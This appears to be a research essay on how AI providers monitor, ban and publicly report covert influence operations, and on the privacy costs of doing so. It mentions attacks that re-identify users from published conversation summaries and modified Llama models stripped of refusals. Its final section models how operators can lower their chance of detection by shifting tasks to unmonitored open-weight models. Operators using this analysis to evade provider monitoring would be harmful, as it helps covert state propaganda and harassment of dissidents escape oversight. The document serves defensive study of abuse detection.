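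Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company asked a privacy lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from clusters of real data it planned to publish. After two weeks, the lab had not identified anyone, though it had linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers it impractical for an attacker to plant chats, because the attacker would not know when Anthropic would take its sample and the chats would have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic.

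Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users already send Claude enormous numbers of messages. The Imperial test is better evidence than the attack about the data Anthropic has released so far. But the attack shows that the safeguards don't guarantee privacy against someone determined enough.

A mathematical guarantee is possible. *Urania* (2025) describes a system for summarising conversations with differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit how much any single conversation can affect the result. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of results S, it requires

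P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with ε set to 25. That is a very weak guarantee, since e²⁵ is about 72 billion, but the noise still reduced the share of correct answers from 100 to 48 percent with Claude models. This protection makes the summaries less useful, because they cover fewer of the topics in the data.

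These protections don't cover a user whom the provider has decided to investigate. When Anthropic's staff trace clusters to accounts in safety work, the company switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check. It has to relax some protections, because staff can't use a summary that reveals nothing about any account to decide which one to ban. The attack on published summaries is also less relevant here, since outsiders never see the results and the user's privacy depends on the staff who do.

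### Identity checks, sharing and publication

Attributing an operation intrudes more on privacy than banning an account does, because the investigator tries to find out who the user is and whom they work for. If Anthropic had misjudged one of the Iranian users whose jobs it checked against public records, it would have compiled a file on an innocent person.

A provider can also ask users for proof of identity. Anthropic can require it when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or a connection from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that don't comply. This may deter a reseller with thousands of invented customers, but it puts a much heavier burden on an Iranian journalist who connects through a VPN and asks Claude to translate a leaked propaganda plan. She shows several of the same signals as an influence operator, and can keep her account only by giving a foreign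 company a document that links her name to her work.

Other organisations may then learn about the account. In the virus case, Anthropic informed governments and other AI companies. Prompts, names and payment details reveal much more about innocent people than website domains and fake account names, which reveal little. Users can't tell from Anthropic's general statements about sharing which of these it passes on.

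Providers also publish details of what people wrote, including people who never chose to use the provider's model. Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, including internal code and working passwords that an engineer had entered while building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company. DeepSeek forwarded requests from someone handling data from a Russian defence agency. Anthropic described both cases in its September 2026 report without naming the users. It had good reason to warn the public that the two companies were exposing their customers' data, but it could have done so with fewer details about the customers' work.

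Anthropic presents this kind of knowledge as a public benefit. It observes in its report that providers will see threats that governments cannot, and that researchers sometimes disclose secrets by accident. Someone worried about surveillance could read the same passage as describing a private intelligence service that collects information from people who believe they are using an office tool.

Dissidents have reason to fear monitoring by model providers, but they have also benefited from it. Monitoring exposed a Chinese law-enforcement user's records of efforts to silence critics abroad, a plan to get Uyghur journalists suspended from social media, and 16 accounts that were building surveillance software for Iran. Abolishing it would leave some dissidents less safe, but the risk remains, because a journalist who loses her account may not be one of the people monitoring protects. In these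 cases the useful evidence came from what suspects wrote, which supports reading what suspicious accounts write but gives little support for collecting identity documents from everyone who uses a VPN.

### The law in the EU and the US

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a provider to have a legal basis for handling personal data, such as a legitimate interest that the user's rights do not outweigh. The provider may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as it needs to for the purpose it is processing the data for. To process data that reveals political opinions, the provider generally also needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent. This makes searching for covert political campaigns more legally sensitive than searching for spam.

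The GDPR does not cover anonymous data. Under draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which Anthropic uses to assess its published research data, data is anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or draw a specific conclusion about an individual. Clio's published clusters may pass these tests, but its safety results would not, because staff can trace them to accounts.

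The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when certain communication and storage companies may disclose what their customers write, and generally requires the government to get a warrant to obtain it. A company may disclose this content voluntarily if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. Congress wrote the act long before today's chatbots, so how it applies to them is uncertain.

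American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, which is why OpenAI keeps suspected images for human review even under zero data retention. No similar duty covers covert political campaigns. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety to the authorities, but few influence operations would meet that condition.

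### When should a provider alert the police?

A shooting in Canada made this a political question in 2026. On 10 February, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and six people at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company told Canada's AI minister in a letter that its software had detected the account and staff had reviewed it, but had found no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify telling the police.

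*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. DW reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

OpenAI then loosened its criteria for sharing account data with the authorities and promised direct contacts with Canadian police, according to The Decoder. The Logic reports that the company would refer the same account under its new rules, and that the federal government had threatened legislation unless OpenAI made changes.

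Lower thresholds for police referrals can also harm users. OpenAI had argued that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. Serious violence is rare, so even a careful screen would send the police to many people who were writing fiction or expressing anger. This is a reasonable argument for a general policy, but it is much weaker for an account that staff had already reviewed and found alarming enough to ban.

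An influence operation seldom poses imminent physical danger, so this debate offers limited guidance. It could matter if an operator called for violence or tried to provoke security forces into acting against named people, as the user in Bangui did. A provider also has to consider which government it would be informing. In several of Anthropic's cases, the sponsor was a state or appeared to be linked to one. The Bangladeshi operator supported a party that had lost power, so a referral could have exposed him to punishment by his political opponents. Telling the social media platforms that carried his videos was a safer way to limit the campaign.

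### Is routine monitoring justified?

The case for monitoring everyone is that each comment in an influence operation can be harmless, and the deception may become clear only when someone compares many requests. A provider also can't limit monitoring to the operators' accounts, because it doesn't yet know who the operators are. If software does nearly all the reading and the provider deletes the text after 30 days, most users will never have a person look at anything they wrote.

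Critics can answer that the harm is usually too small to justify watching everyone. Most of the operations providers have exposed reached few real people, while storing conversations affects every user. Stored conversations can leak, and governments can demand them. People may also write less freely if they know somebody might read their questions. Mehta warns that even published summaries could deter users from asking about mental health, domestic violence or misconduct at work.

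Much of the disagreement is about whether it is an intrusion for a program to read users' data. Users who object only to human readers should be fairly comfortable with automatic screening, especially if the company records each time a person reads their data. But anyone who fears what a future owner or government might do with the records has reason to object to the storage itself.

A provider could, however, store logs without screening them, keeping them sealed for 30 days and opening them only after outside evidence pointed to an account. Under this policy, Anthropic could still have investigated Radio Lengo Songo and the Kenyan posts, since both investigations began with tips, but it might have missed the other seven operations in its September 2026 report. Several of those seven were small, though, and Anthropic did not disclose how many innocent people's conversations its staff read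 to find them.

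## Do bans stop operations or reduce their reach?

Detection reduces innocent users' privacy somewhat, so it matters what the resulting bans achieve. A ban prevents little harm if the operation had almost no audience, and it barely hinders the operators if the model was not helping them much. Banned operators may also open new accounts or switch to another company's model.

### How far the operations spread

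The table sorts 18 influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic reported between October 2025 and October 2026 by Breakout Scale rating. It includes "Nine-emdash Line", a small network that attacked Philippine and Hong Kong pro-democracy figures in English and Cantonese. Anvilogic, a security company, reports that OpenAI rated the network Two on the scale.

| Category | Operations | Number |
|---|---|---|
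| One | Tech and Tariffs; Kenyan political posts | 2 |
| Two | Stop News; Nine-emdash Line; Data Center Bandwagon; LKM Company; Malaysian election platform; exiled Iranian opposition | 6 |
| Three | Fish Food; International Burke Institute; Iranian state institutions; pro-Awami League fake news; campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | 5 |
| Four | Trolling Stone; No Bell; Radio Lengo Songo; Bogus Bylines (articles) | 4 |
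| Five | Dark Clark | 1 |

Ten of the 18 operations reached Category Three or higher, whereas OpenAI had rated none of the five in its May 2024 report above Two. The higher ratings do not show that AI made propaganda more effective, because all five operations rated Four or Five got material into news outlets, a tactic much older than chatbots. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI thought its two October 2026 cases closely resembled complex operations from before the AI era, with AI making some of the work easier.

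"Dark Clark" became OpenAI's first Category Five because a politician responded to one of its stories. According to Huo, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring entry to people who said they supported Stepan Bandera, though he may well have held that view already.

An operation with a small following can be rated above one with a much larger potential audience. OpenAI placed "No Bell" and "Trolling Stone" at the low end of Category Four because African and Argentine news sites had published some of their articles. On Facebook, one "No Bell" Page had about 3,000 followers and three new ones had almost none, while typical "Trolling Stone" posts drew fewer than ten reactions. "Fish Food" had a far larger potential audience because Rybar, the network behind it, had about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. But OpenAI rated "Fish Food" lower, at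 the top of Category Three, because it saw no mainstream outlet amplifying the operation's content.

In 2024, OpenAI found that networks posting about elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union did not go viral or build lasting audiences. The deception in the report that attracted the most attention was a hoax about the use of AI that was not itself produced by AI.

A post with few likes and shares may still have had an effect. CyberScoop calls engagement from outsiders an imperfect but important indicator of impact. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that people are more likely to believe a claim after seeing it repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Repeated versions of a post could therefore influence a reader who never reacts to any of them, but a reader is unlikely to see many versions if the posts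 have single-digit view counts.

### Seven tweets from one prompt

The "Fish Food" case offers a rare comparison between posts that the same model wrote at the same time. The model wrote seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. The least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

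AI wrote both tweets, so that cannot explain why one did so much better. OpenAI concluded that the accounts' follower counts probably mattered more. If so, a network with large accounts could keep much of its reach after losing access to ChatGPT, as long as someone else wrote the posts.

The larger account had about 730 times as many followers, but its tweet had about 2,600 times as many views, so followers may not fully explain the difference. The wording, the time of posting or X's recommendations could explain the rest. The operators may also have posted the tweet they liked best from their largest account.

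The comparison is also weak evidence about what AI contributed, because it includes no tweets by human writers. A skilled propagandist using the same large account might have drawn 300,000 views, or only 50,000. Six tweets are a very small sample, and view counts do not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

The same accounts could provide a better test because they appear to have also posted some material that OpenAI's models did not write. A researcher could compare the two kinds of post within each account, so that differences between accounts would not affect the result. However, another company's model might have written some of the other posts.

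Views can vary widely on a single account. The Russian operation "Stop News" had a TikTok channel with about 1,900 followers. OpenAI reports that the most popular of the channel's 56 videos had 63,300 views and the least popular had 87. TikTok shows people videos from accounts they do not follow, so a small account can sometimes reach a large audience.

### What changed when a propaganda site adopted AI

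In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied the propaganda site DC Weekly before and after it started using a language model. The site claimed to be an American news outlet, but its journalists were invented and it belonged to a Russian influence network. It originally copied articles almost word for word from a few sites, mainly the hyperpartisan Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. On 20 September 2023, its operators began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, many from Fox News and Russian state media.

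The researchers could date the change because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes. One note described an article as favouring Republicans and Donald Trump, as instructed. Other notes contained importance scores for possible source articles, so the operators probably also used AI to choose which stories to copy.

The study covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After adopting AI, the site published about 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its more active period beforehand. The researchers used that period as the baseline because output had slumped in the two months before the site adopted AI, and comparing against those months would have exaggerated the increase.

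Wack and colleagues also measured the range of topics using entropy, which is higher when a text is spread more evenly over several topics:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that deals with topic i, out of 28 topics. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which means that a typical article mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the whole site covered more of them. The wider range of sources is more direct evidence that coverage broadened. Coverage of guns and crime also increased, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

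In a survey experiment, DC Weekly's AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as its earlier ones. AI seems to have let the site publish more without making its articles less convincing, but there is no sign that it made each article more effective.

The study doesn't compare the site with one that kept working without AI, and the researchers acknowledge that the operators may have made other changes at the same time. It also measures how much the site published rather than how many people read it. The stories that spread most widely were carefully invented, including a false claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that claim on social media. The researchers think the rewritten news served mainly as a backdrop for such stories, so AI may have helped the false claim indirectly by making the site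 look like a real newspaper.

### How persuasive AI is in conversation

AI has a much clearer advantage when it can talk with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

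The table shows how much human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it. The last row comes from the second experiment, in which debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Effect of humans (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
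| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI itself moved opinion by roughly 13 points. In another experiment, it raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

These results would transfer poorly to most campaigns in providers' reports. The participants had agreed to take part, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas a stranger may scroll past a fake account's comment in a second.

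AI's advantage also depended on how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An operator who asks for comments of under 200 characters gives up the length that made AI more persuasive than people.

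The limited AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, and it never gets tired. An operation that used AI for long private conversations could be much more effective than one that posts comments. It would also be harder to detect from public posts.

### "Stop News" after the first ban

If a model mainly helps operators produce more text, losing access to it should mainly reduce their output until they find a replacement. The operation "Stop News" is the best-documented example of what happens after a ban. OpenAI first described it in October 2024, and other companies then also acted against it. The operators, who appeared to work for a Russian marketing company, then obtained new ChatGPT accounts and continued writing for the same fake news outlets. OpenAI banned those accounts too and published a second report in October 2025.

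The operators had changed how they worked. In 2024 they had made unusually heavy use of AI-generated images, but the new accounts requested few. They now used ChatGPT mostly for text, including scripts for short news videos. OpenAI describes the most elaborate method:

1. The operators generated a video script in Russian.
2. They divided it into pieces of two sentences each.
3. ChatGPT wrote a video prompt for each piece, apparently for use with another company's model.
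4. ChatGPT translated the whole script into French.

Some videos featured an AI-generated newsreader that OpenAI's models do not appear to have made. Videos of it praising Russia were on TikTok by January 2025, three months after OpenAI's first report.

The second campaign was not popular. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The operation's YouTube channel did better, with about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that people shared the videos elsewhere or that news media cited them.

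OpenAI lowered the operation's rating from Three to Two to correct its original assessment, so the change is not evidence that the ban worked. It had given the higher rating largely because several British websites seemed to have formed partnerships with the operation. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the websites without their administrators' knowledge.

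OpenAI might have to correct its rating of "Trolling Stone" in a similar way. The rating of Four depends on articles on Argentine news sites, but OpenAI could not confirm how the operators submitted the articles or why the sites accepted them.

VIGINUM reported a drastic decline in AI-generated images from "Stop News" after OpenAI and Meta published their findings, which is better evidence that enforcement affected the operation. If VIGINUM based this on the images the operation published, the operators had not moved the same work to another image generator. But they may have cut back because they lost their accounts or because people could now use the reports to recognize their images. The bans and the publicity came too close together to separate their effects.

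### Other operators who came back

Other operators have continued after losing accounts. The Kenyan user Anthropic banned was already a repeat offender when OpenAI passed on the tip. In the "No Bell" case, OpenAI found references to Facebook Pages aimed at Zambia and Namibia that earlier takedowns had removed, so the operators had apparently kept going.

Public exposure did not stop the network behind DC Weekly. The BBC, working with researchers at Clemson University, exposed the site in December 2023. Wack and colleagues report that in the following months, several sites appeared that used the same methods and claimed to be news outlets from other American cities. The operators could replace the site quickly because its design came from a standard template and AI could fill it with articles.

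These cases do not show how often bans work, because operators who give up after a ban do not appear in a second report. When a year passes between reports, the operation may have been active during that time on new accounts that the provider had not yet found.

Losing a social media account may hurt an operation more than losing access to a model, because a new chatbot subscription costs little while a new Facebook Page starts with no followers. When Meta removed the "No Bell" Page, the operators lost 3,000 followers, an audience they would have needed time or money to rebuild. The campaign against Japan's prime minister went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, but its operators reported that platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days.

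### Why was the reach so low?

The audiences may have been small because companies acted early. OpenAI argued that the Burke Institute mattered less for its current audience than for what its operators could build on later. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described "Data Center Bandwagon" as Chinese operators testing narratives, and a test may be small on purpose. But operations don't always gain an audience with time. "Stop News" was still attracting few followers about ten months after OpenAI first exposed it.

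Poor work is another explanation. A caption in one "Stop News" video contained a French grammatical error that was not in ChatGPT's translation, which suggests that no fluent speaker had checked the caption. A Telegram channel connected with the Burke campaign posed as an American outlet and promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Better AI could fix such mistakes only if the operators used it for every step.

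Some operators may not need a large audience. OpenAI thought "Trolling Stone" was designed to create the appearance of engagement, which would fit the operation's daily quota of posts for each fake account. A contractor paid to produce a set number of posts can do so even if nobody reads them.

Providers may also be more likely to find weak operations than strong ones, because careless operators leave more evidence in their prompts. Journalists and academics, rather than OpenAI, exposed DC Weekly, which had used an OpenAI model and spread a story as far as Congress. OpenAI did not begin its public reporting until two months later, so this case is weak evidence of what it would catch now.

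### The missing comparison group

To measure what a ban achieves, researchers would need to compare banned operations with similar ones that remained active. Suppose a banned operation's posts fall from 10,000 views a week to 4,000. If similar operations that kept their accounts fall from 10,000 to 7,000 because an election has ended, the ban did not cause the whole decline. The estimated effect is

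(4,000 − 10,000) − (7,000 − 10,000) = −3,000 views a week

so the ban accounts for only half of the fall. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation could help explain why reach is low. If the comparison operations grew while the banned ones stopped, early action would be the likely reason. If the comparison operations also stayed small without any intervention, weak operators or a lack of interest would be more plausible.

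A provider could create a fair comparison by banning some operations immediately and others after a short, randomly chosen delay. Deliberately leaving a propaganda campaign active would be hard to justify if it endangered anyone, but the provider could limit the trial to small campaigns. It could also use delays that happen anyway, such as when a backlog means investigators reach one operation weeks after another.

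To measure a ban's effect on an operation, researchers would have to track its public posts rather than its use of the model, because a closed account's usage falls to zero whether the operators quit or switch to a competitor. They would also need to know when social media platforms acted. If OpenAI closes an account and shares its evidence, and Meta removes the operation's Pages the next day, either company's decision could explain a fall in views. Cases in which only one company acted would help separate the two effects.

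Finding out whether providers mostly catch weak operations requires a different comparison. Researchers could take operations that social media companies or journalists discovered independently and ask a provider which ones used its model, and which of those it had already found. If the operations it missed reached far more people than the ones it found, the low reach of operations in its reports would partly reflect what it was able to detect.

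The overlap could also give a rough estimate of how many operations exist. Suppose a provider has found 30 operations, outsiders have found 40 that used its model, and 12 appear on both lists. The provider found 12 of the outsiders' 40, or 30 percent. If its 30 cases are also 30 percent of the total, there are about 100 operations altogether:

30 × 40 ÷ 12 = 100

This works only if the two groups search independently. In practice they exchange tips, which puts more operations on both lists and makes the estimate too low. Operations that are hard for everyone to find, such as those that rely on private conversations, would also be missing from both lists.

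## Can provider monitoring work when operators run open-weight models?

Operators can avoid a provider's bans and records by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own computers. The model's developer then doesn't see their prompts. One of the most detailed descriptions of an operation that claims to work this way comes from a user who told ChatGPT about it.

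### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI says the user who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi was associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user called the work "cyber special operations", meaning covert influence operations against opponents in China and abroad.

The request came in mid-October 2025, after Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan had six parts:

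1. Post and amplify negative comments about her.
2. Attack her position on immigration, partly by emailing Japanese politicians in the names of invented foreign residents.
3. Use fake accounts and real internet users to create pressure over the cost of living.
4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Stir up anger about American tariffs, to distract from Japan's relations with China.
6. Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

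ChatGPT refused, but the status report that the user submitted two weeks later covered every part except Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had also asked Japanese influencers for support. The refusal seems to have delayed the campaign by two weeks at most.

The material OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models. On Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, one account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators probably had another image generator.

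The user's reports suggest that other models were available to them. In one monthly report, the user said that teams in the province had experimented with three open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which are Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. Other updates described using AI to monitor and profile people, translate, create content and write internal documents.

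The human effort was also large. One report claimed that 300 operators in the province worked on influence operations, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. Yet even with local models, one unit rarely found an audience. Of the 50,000 posts it recorded across more than 200 Western platforms, less than 0.3 percent drew more than 300 shares or comments.

Shares and comments are a poor measure of harassment, however, because it can succeed by reaching only one person. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong way to judge Chinese operations. The user described operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and plain-clothes officers who put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. Some reports claimed that dissidents had posted less or given up altogether.

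### What OpenAI could confirm

OpenAI could check the user's claims only where the operators had left public traces.

| Claim by the user | What OpenAI found | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The Takaichi campaign went ahead | The rare hashtag, matching memes and accounts created in late October 2025 | Strong |
| Operators spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian | An X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" and a 2023 news report of the hoax | Strong that it happened, weaker on who did it |
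| Operators impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts resembling the dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 | Moderate |
| False complaints led X to restrict Hui Bo's account | The account was restricted, but OpenAI could not confirm the complaints | Moderate |
| 300 operators worked in one province | No outside confirmation | Weak |
| Teams tried DeepSeek, Qwen and YOLO | No direct confirmation, though other Chinese users had sought to use open-weight models | Weak to moderate |

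One X account connected several of the targets. In January 2025 it posted nine replies to a tweet by the dissident "Teacher Li" about a study by Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group. It then posted nothing until 19 November, when it published five tweets with the anti-Takaichi hashtag. By then other accounts were using a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese. A YouTube channel put both versions under the same video, which suggests the operators had corrected their mistake. None of the channel's copies of the video had more than four views by late November.

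OpenAI could not confirm the claim about local models. It is believable, because it appears in a routine report and "experimented" is a modest word, but it does not show that DeepSeek or Qwen wrote the posts against Takaichi. The user preferred to have ChatGPT polish the reports, even though colleagues apparently had other models available.

### Other operations that run their own models

The Russian network CopyCop provides stronger evidence of self-hosting. It runs fake news sites and, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Register* (2025), launched more than 200 in 2025 with the backing of Russian military intelligence. The security company Recorded Future (2025) found that the network was probably writing articles with two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama-3-8b, which had been altered so that they no longer refused harmful requests. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* puts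 the network's output at thousands of stories a day.

Meta developed Llama, but it had no CopyCop account to close. It could act only if the network's material appeared on Facebook or Instagram, where its evidence would be the posts and the accounts sharing them.

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a more ambitious system. The researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson found the 399 pages, and the New York Times first reported on them in August 2025. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that GoLaxy's main product is the "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System". The company collects data, builds precise profiles of people and uses AI to spread propaganda, according to *The GoLaxy Documents*, the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's archive of the papers.

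Defense One (2025) reports that GoLaxy has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. A research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) says GoLaxy's public AI platform works with DeepSeek-R1 and with supercomputers from Sugon, a Chinese company that invested in GoLaxy. GoLaxy could therefore run a capable model without an American provider, but its propaganda system may not have used the same model. Companies may also exaggerate in documents meant to win customers.

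GoLaxy has competitors. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes for-profit firms that help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad through social media. A firm that builds a system around an open-weight model can sell that system to many clients, who wouldn't need the skills to run a model themselves.

The newest cases involve agents, AI systems that operate software and complete tasks with little supervision. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that operators in Iran, China and Israel built agents on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts and filled them with political posts. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from doing this.

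According to a reprint of their New York Times article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), US officials and security researchers concluded that the Chinese and Iranian campaigns were state-backed and traced two others to private Israeli companies. One of the companies was allegedly IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm whose agents created thousands of accounts and posted both for and against Israel's prime minister. The Iranian accounts posed as Americans and had nearly 80,000 followers. Much of this comes from unnamed officials, who also called the campaigns crude.

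Meta's own figures partly support the Iranian case. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* reports that Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran. About 79,400 accounts followed the Instagram ones, and the personas claimed to live in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. The matching follower count and personas suggest that this was the campaign the officials described. If so, it had only 35 accounts on Meta's sites, which a few people could have run by hand.

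Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that Meta had not yet seen hostile groups use agents extensively at scale. This is hard to reconcile with the thousands of accounts attributed to IntelEye, though timing may explain the difference. The report mainly covers the first half of the year, whereas the newspaper dates the IntelEye campaign to the summer.

### How good and how cheap are open-weight models?

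Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through their provider. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its earlier estimate was three months.

Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of 6–7 months in cyber capabilities, as of October 2026, and about 7 months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute found a gap of 4–7 months in cyber capabilities.

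*How far behind are open models?* gives a longer estimate. Across 17 benchmarks, it finds that open models lag closed ones by 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions are secret. The private results may be a better guide, because developers can tune a model to a public test. Even by that estimate, an operator could download a model roughly as capable as the best closed model from ten months earlier.

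The cost of running a model depends mainly on its size. Llama-3-8b has about 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each and fit on one good consumer graphics card. The largest open-weight model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, its parameters would need 1,400 gigabytes, or at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

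Suppose an operator can rent such a processor for $2 an hour. Running Kimi K3 around the clock would cost about $26,000 a month. If the small model wrote 1,000 tokens a second across many articles at once, it could produce 3,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each in 50 minutes. Producing that many every day would cost less than $2 a day. The rent and speed are assumptions, and the operator would also have to pay for staff, websites and accounts. But these figures suggest that computing is a minor expense for a fake newsroom.

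An operator who does not want to manage hardware can pay a hosting company for API access to an open-weight model. Tunguz, an investor, calculated in July 2026 that the typical leading open-weight model cost about 15 percent less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. That saving is too small to explain why a political operator would switch, and avoiding a ban is a better reason.

Most influence work does not need the best model. CopyCop apparently used a small model from 2024 to fill its sites, and the propaganda site DC Weekly used the older GPT-3 to increase its output. If a model already writes acceptable 200-character comments, better mathematical ability makes it little more useful for this work. The operators' follower counts, media contacts and knowledge of the audience are likely to matter more than the choice of model.

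Some tasks are more demanding. An agent that opens accounts has to recover when a website changes, and one that befriends an official has to stay consistent for weeks. Better models would probably help with both, so the lag in open-weight models may give defenders a few months to prepare before agents that do these tasks well can be downloaded.

### Why do operators still use American models?

Many operators still used ChatGPT and Claude in 2026, although they had capable alternatives throughout the year. OpenAI said it could not determine why the two Chinese operations it described in June had used American AI to attack American AI, which it called ironic. In October it also banned Russian and Iranian operators. Bot Mutiny reports that the Russians used VPNs to get around OpenAI's ban on access from their country. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, cites Iranian state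 propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

Convenience is one likely reason some operators still use hosted models. Each of Politology's subscriptions cost little more than €20 a month and needed no server or engineer. American models may also write more natural English, which would matter to a team in China posing as American householders. A ban is also a mild penalty, since many banned operators can open another account.

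Operators may also see less need to hide office work than propaganda. That would fit the Chinese law-enforcement user, whose unit seems to have had its own models for other work. No direct evidence supports any of these explanations.

The cases also do not show what share of operators still use hosted models. OpenAI and Anthropic can count only the operations that use their models. If 100 others moved to local models in 2026, the companies would see at most a drop in activity, which could also mean that operators had become more careful or that detection had worsened.

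### A formula for partial coverage

Many operators use more than one model, and a provider needs to notice only part of the work. Suppose a campaign has n separate tasks. The operators do each one on a monitored model with probability q, and the provider notices each task done there with probability d. A task therefore exposes the campaign with probability qd. If the tasks are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is

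1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

With 10 tasks and a 10 percent chance of noticing each, the result depends on q as follows:

| Share of tasks on the monitored model (q) | Chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|
| 100% | 65% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 10% | 10% |

When qd is small, the chance of detection is roughly nqd, so cutting q from 50 to 10 percent makes detection about four times less likely. Detection becomes more likely over a long campaign. If the operators did ten tasks a week for six months, or 260 in all, the formula would give a 93 percent chance even with q at 10 percent.

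That figure is far too optimistic, because real tasks are not independent. A team usually chooses its tools once, not separately for each task. Suppose half of all teams do everything on the monitored model and the other half never use it. The average chance of detection over ten tasks is then half of 65 percent, or about 33 percent, instead of 40. The provider's failures are also correlated, since a screen that misses one comment will probably miss nine more like it. If the provider always notices either all of a team's tasks or none, the average chance falls to 5 percent, however many tasks there are.

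Tasks also differ in how much they reveal. Suppose nine of a campaign's ten tasks are writing comments, each with a 2 percent chance of exposing the campaign, and the tenth is writing a status report, with a 50 percent chance. Operators who move the comments to a local model but keep the report on ChatGPT have moved 90 percent of their work but still face a 50 percent chance of detection. Moving only the report would cut that chance to about 17 percent. The Chinese law-enforcement user took roughly the first approach, which is why the case became public.

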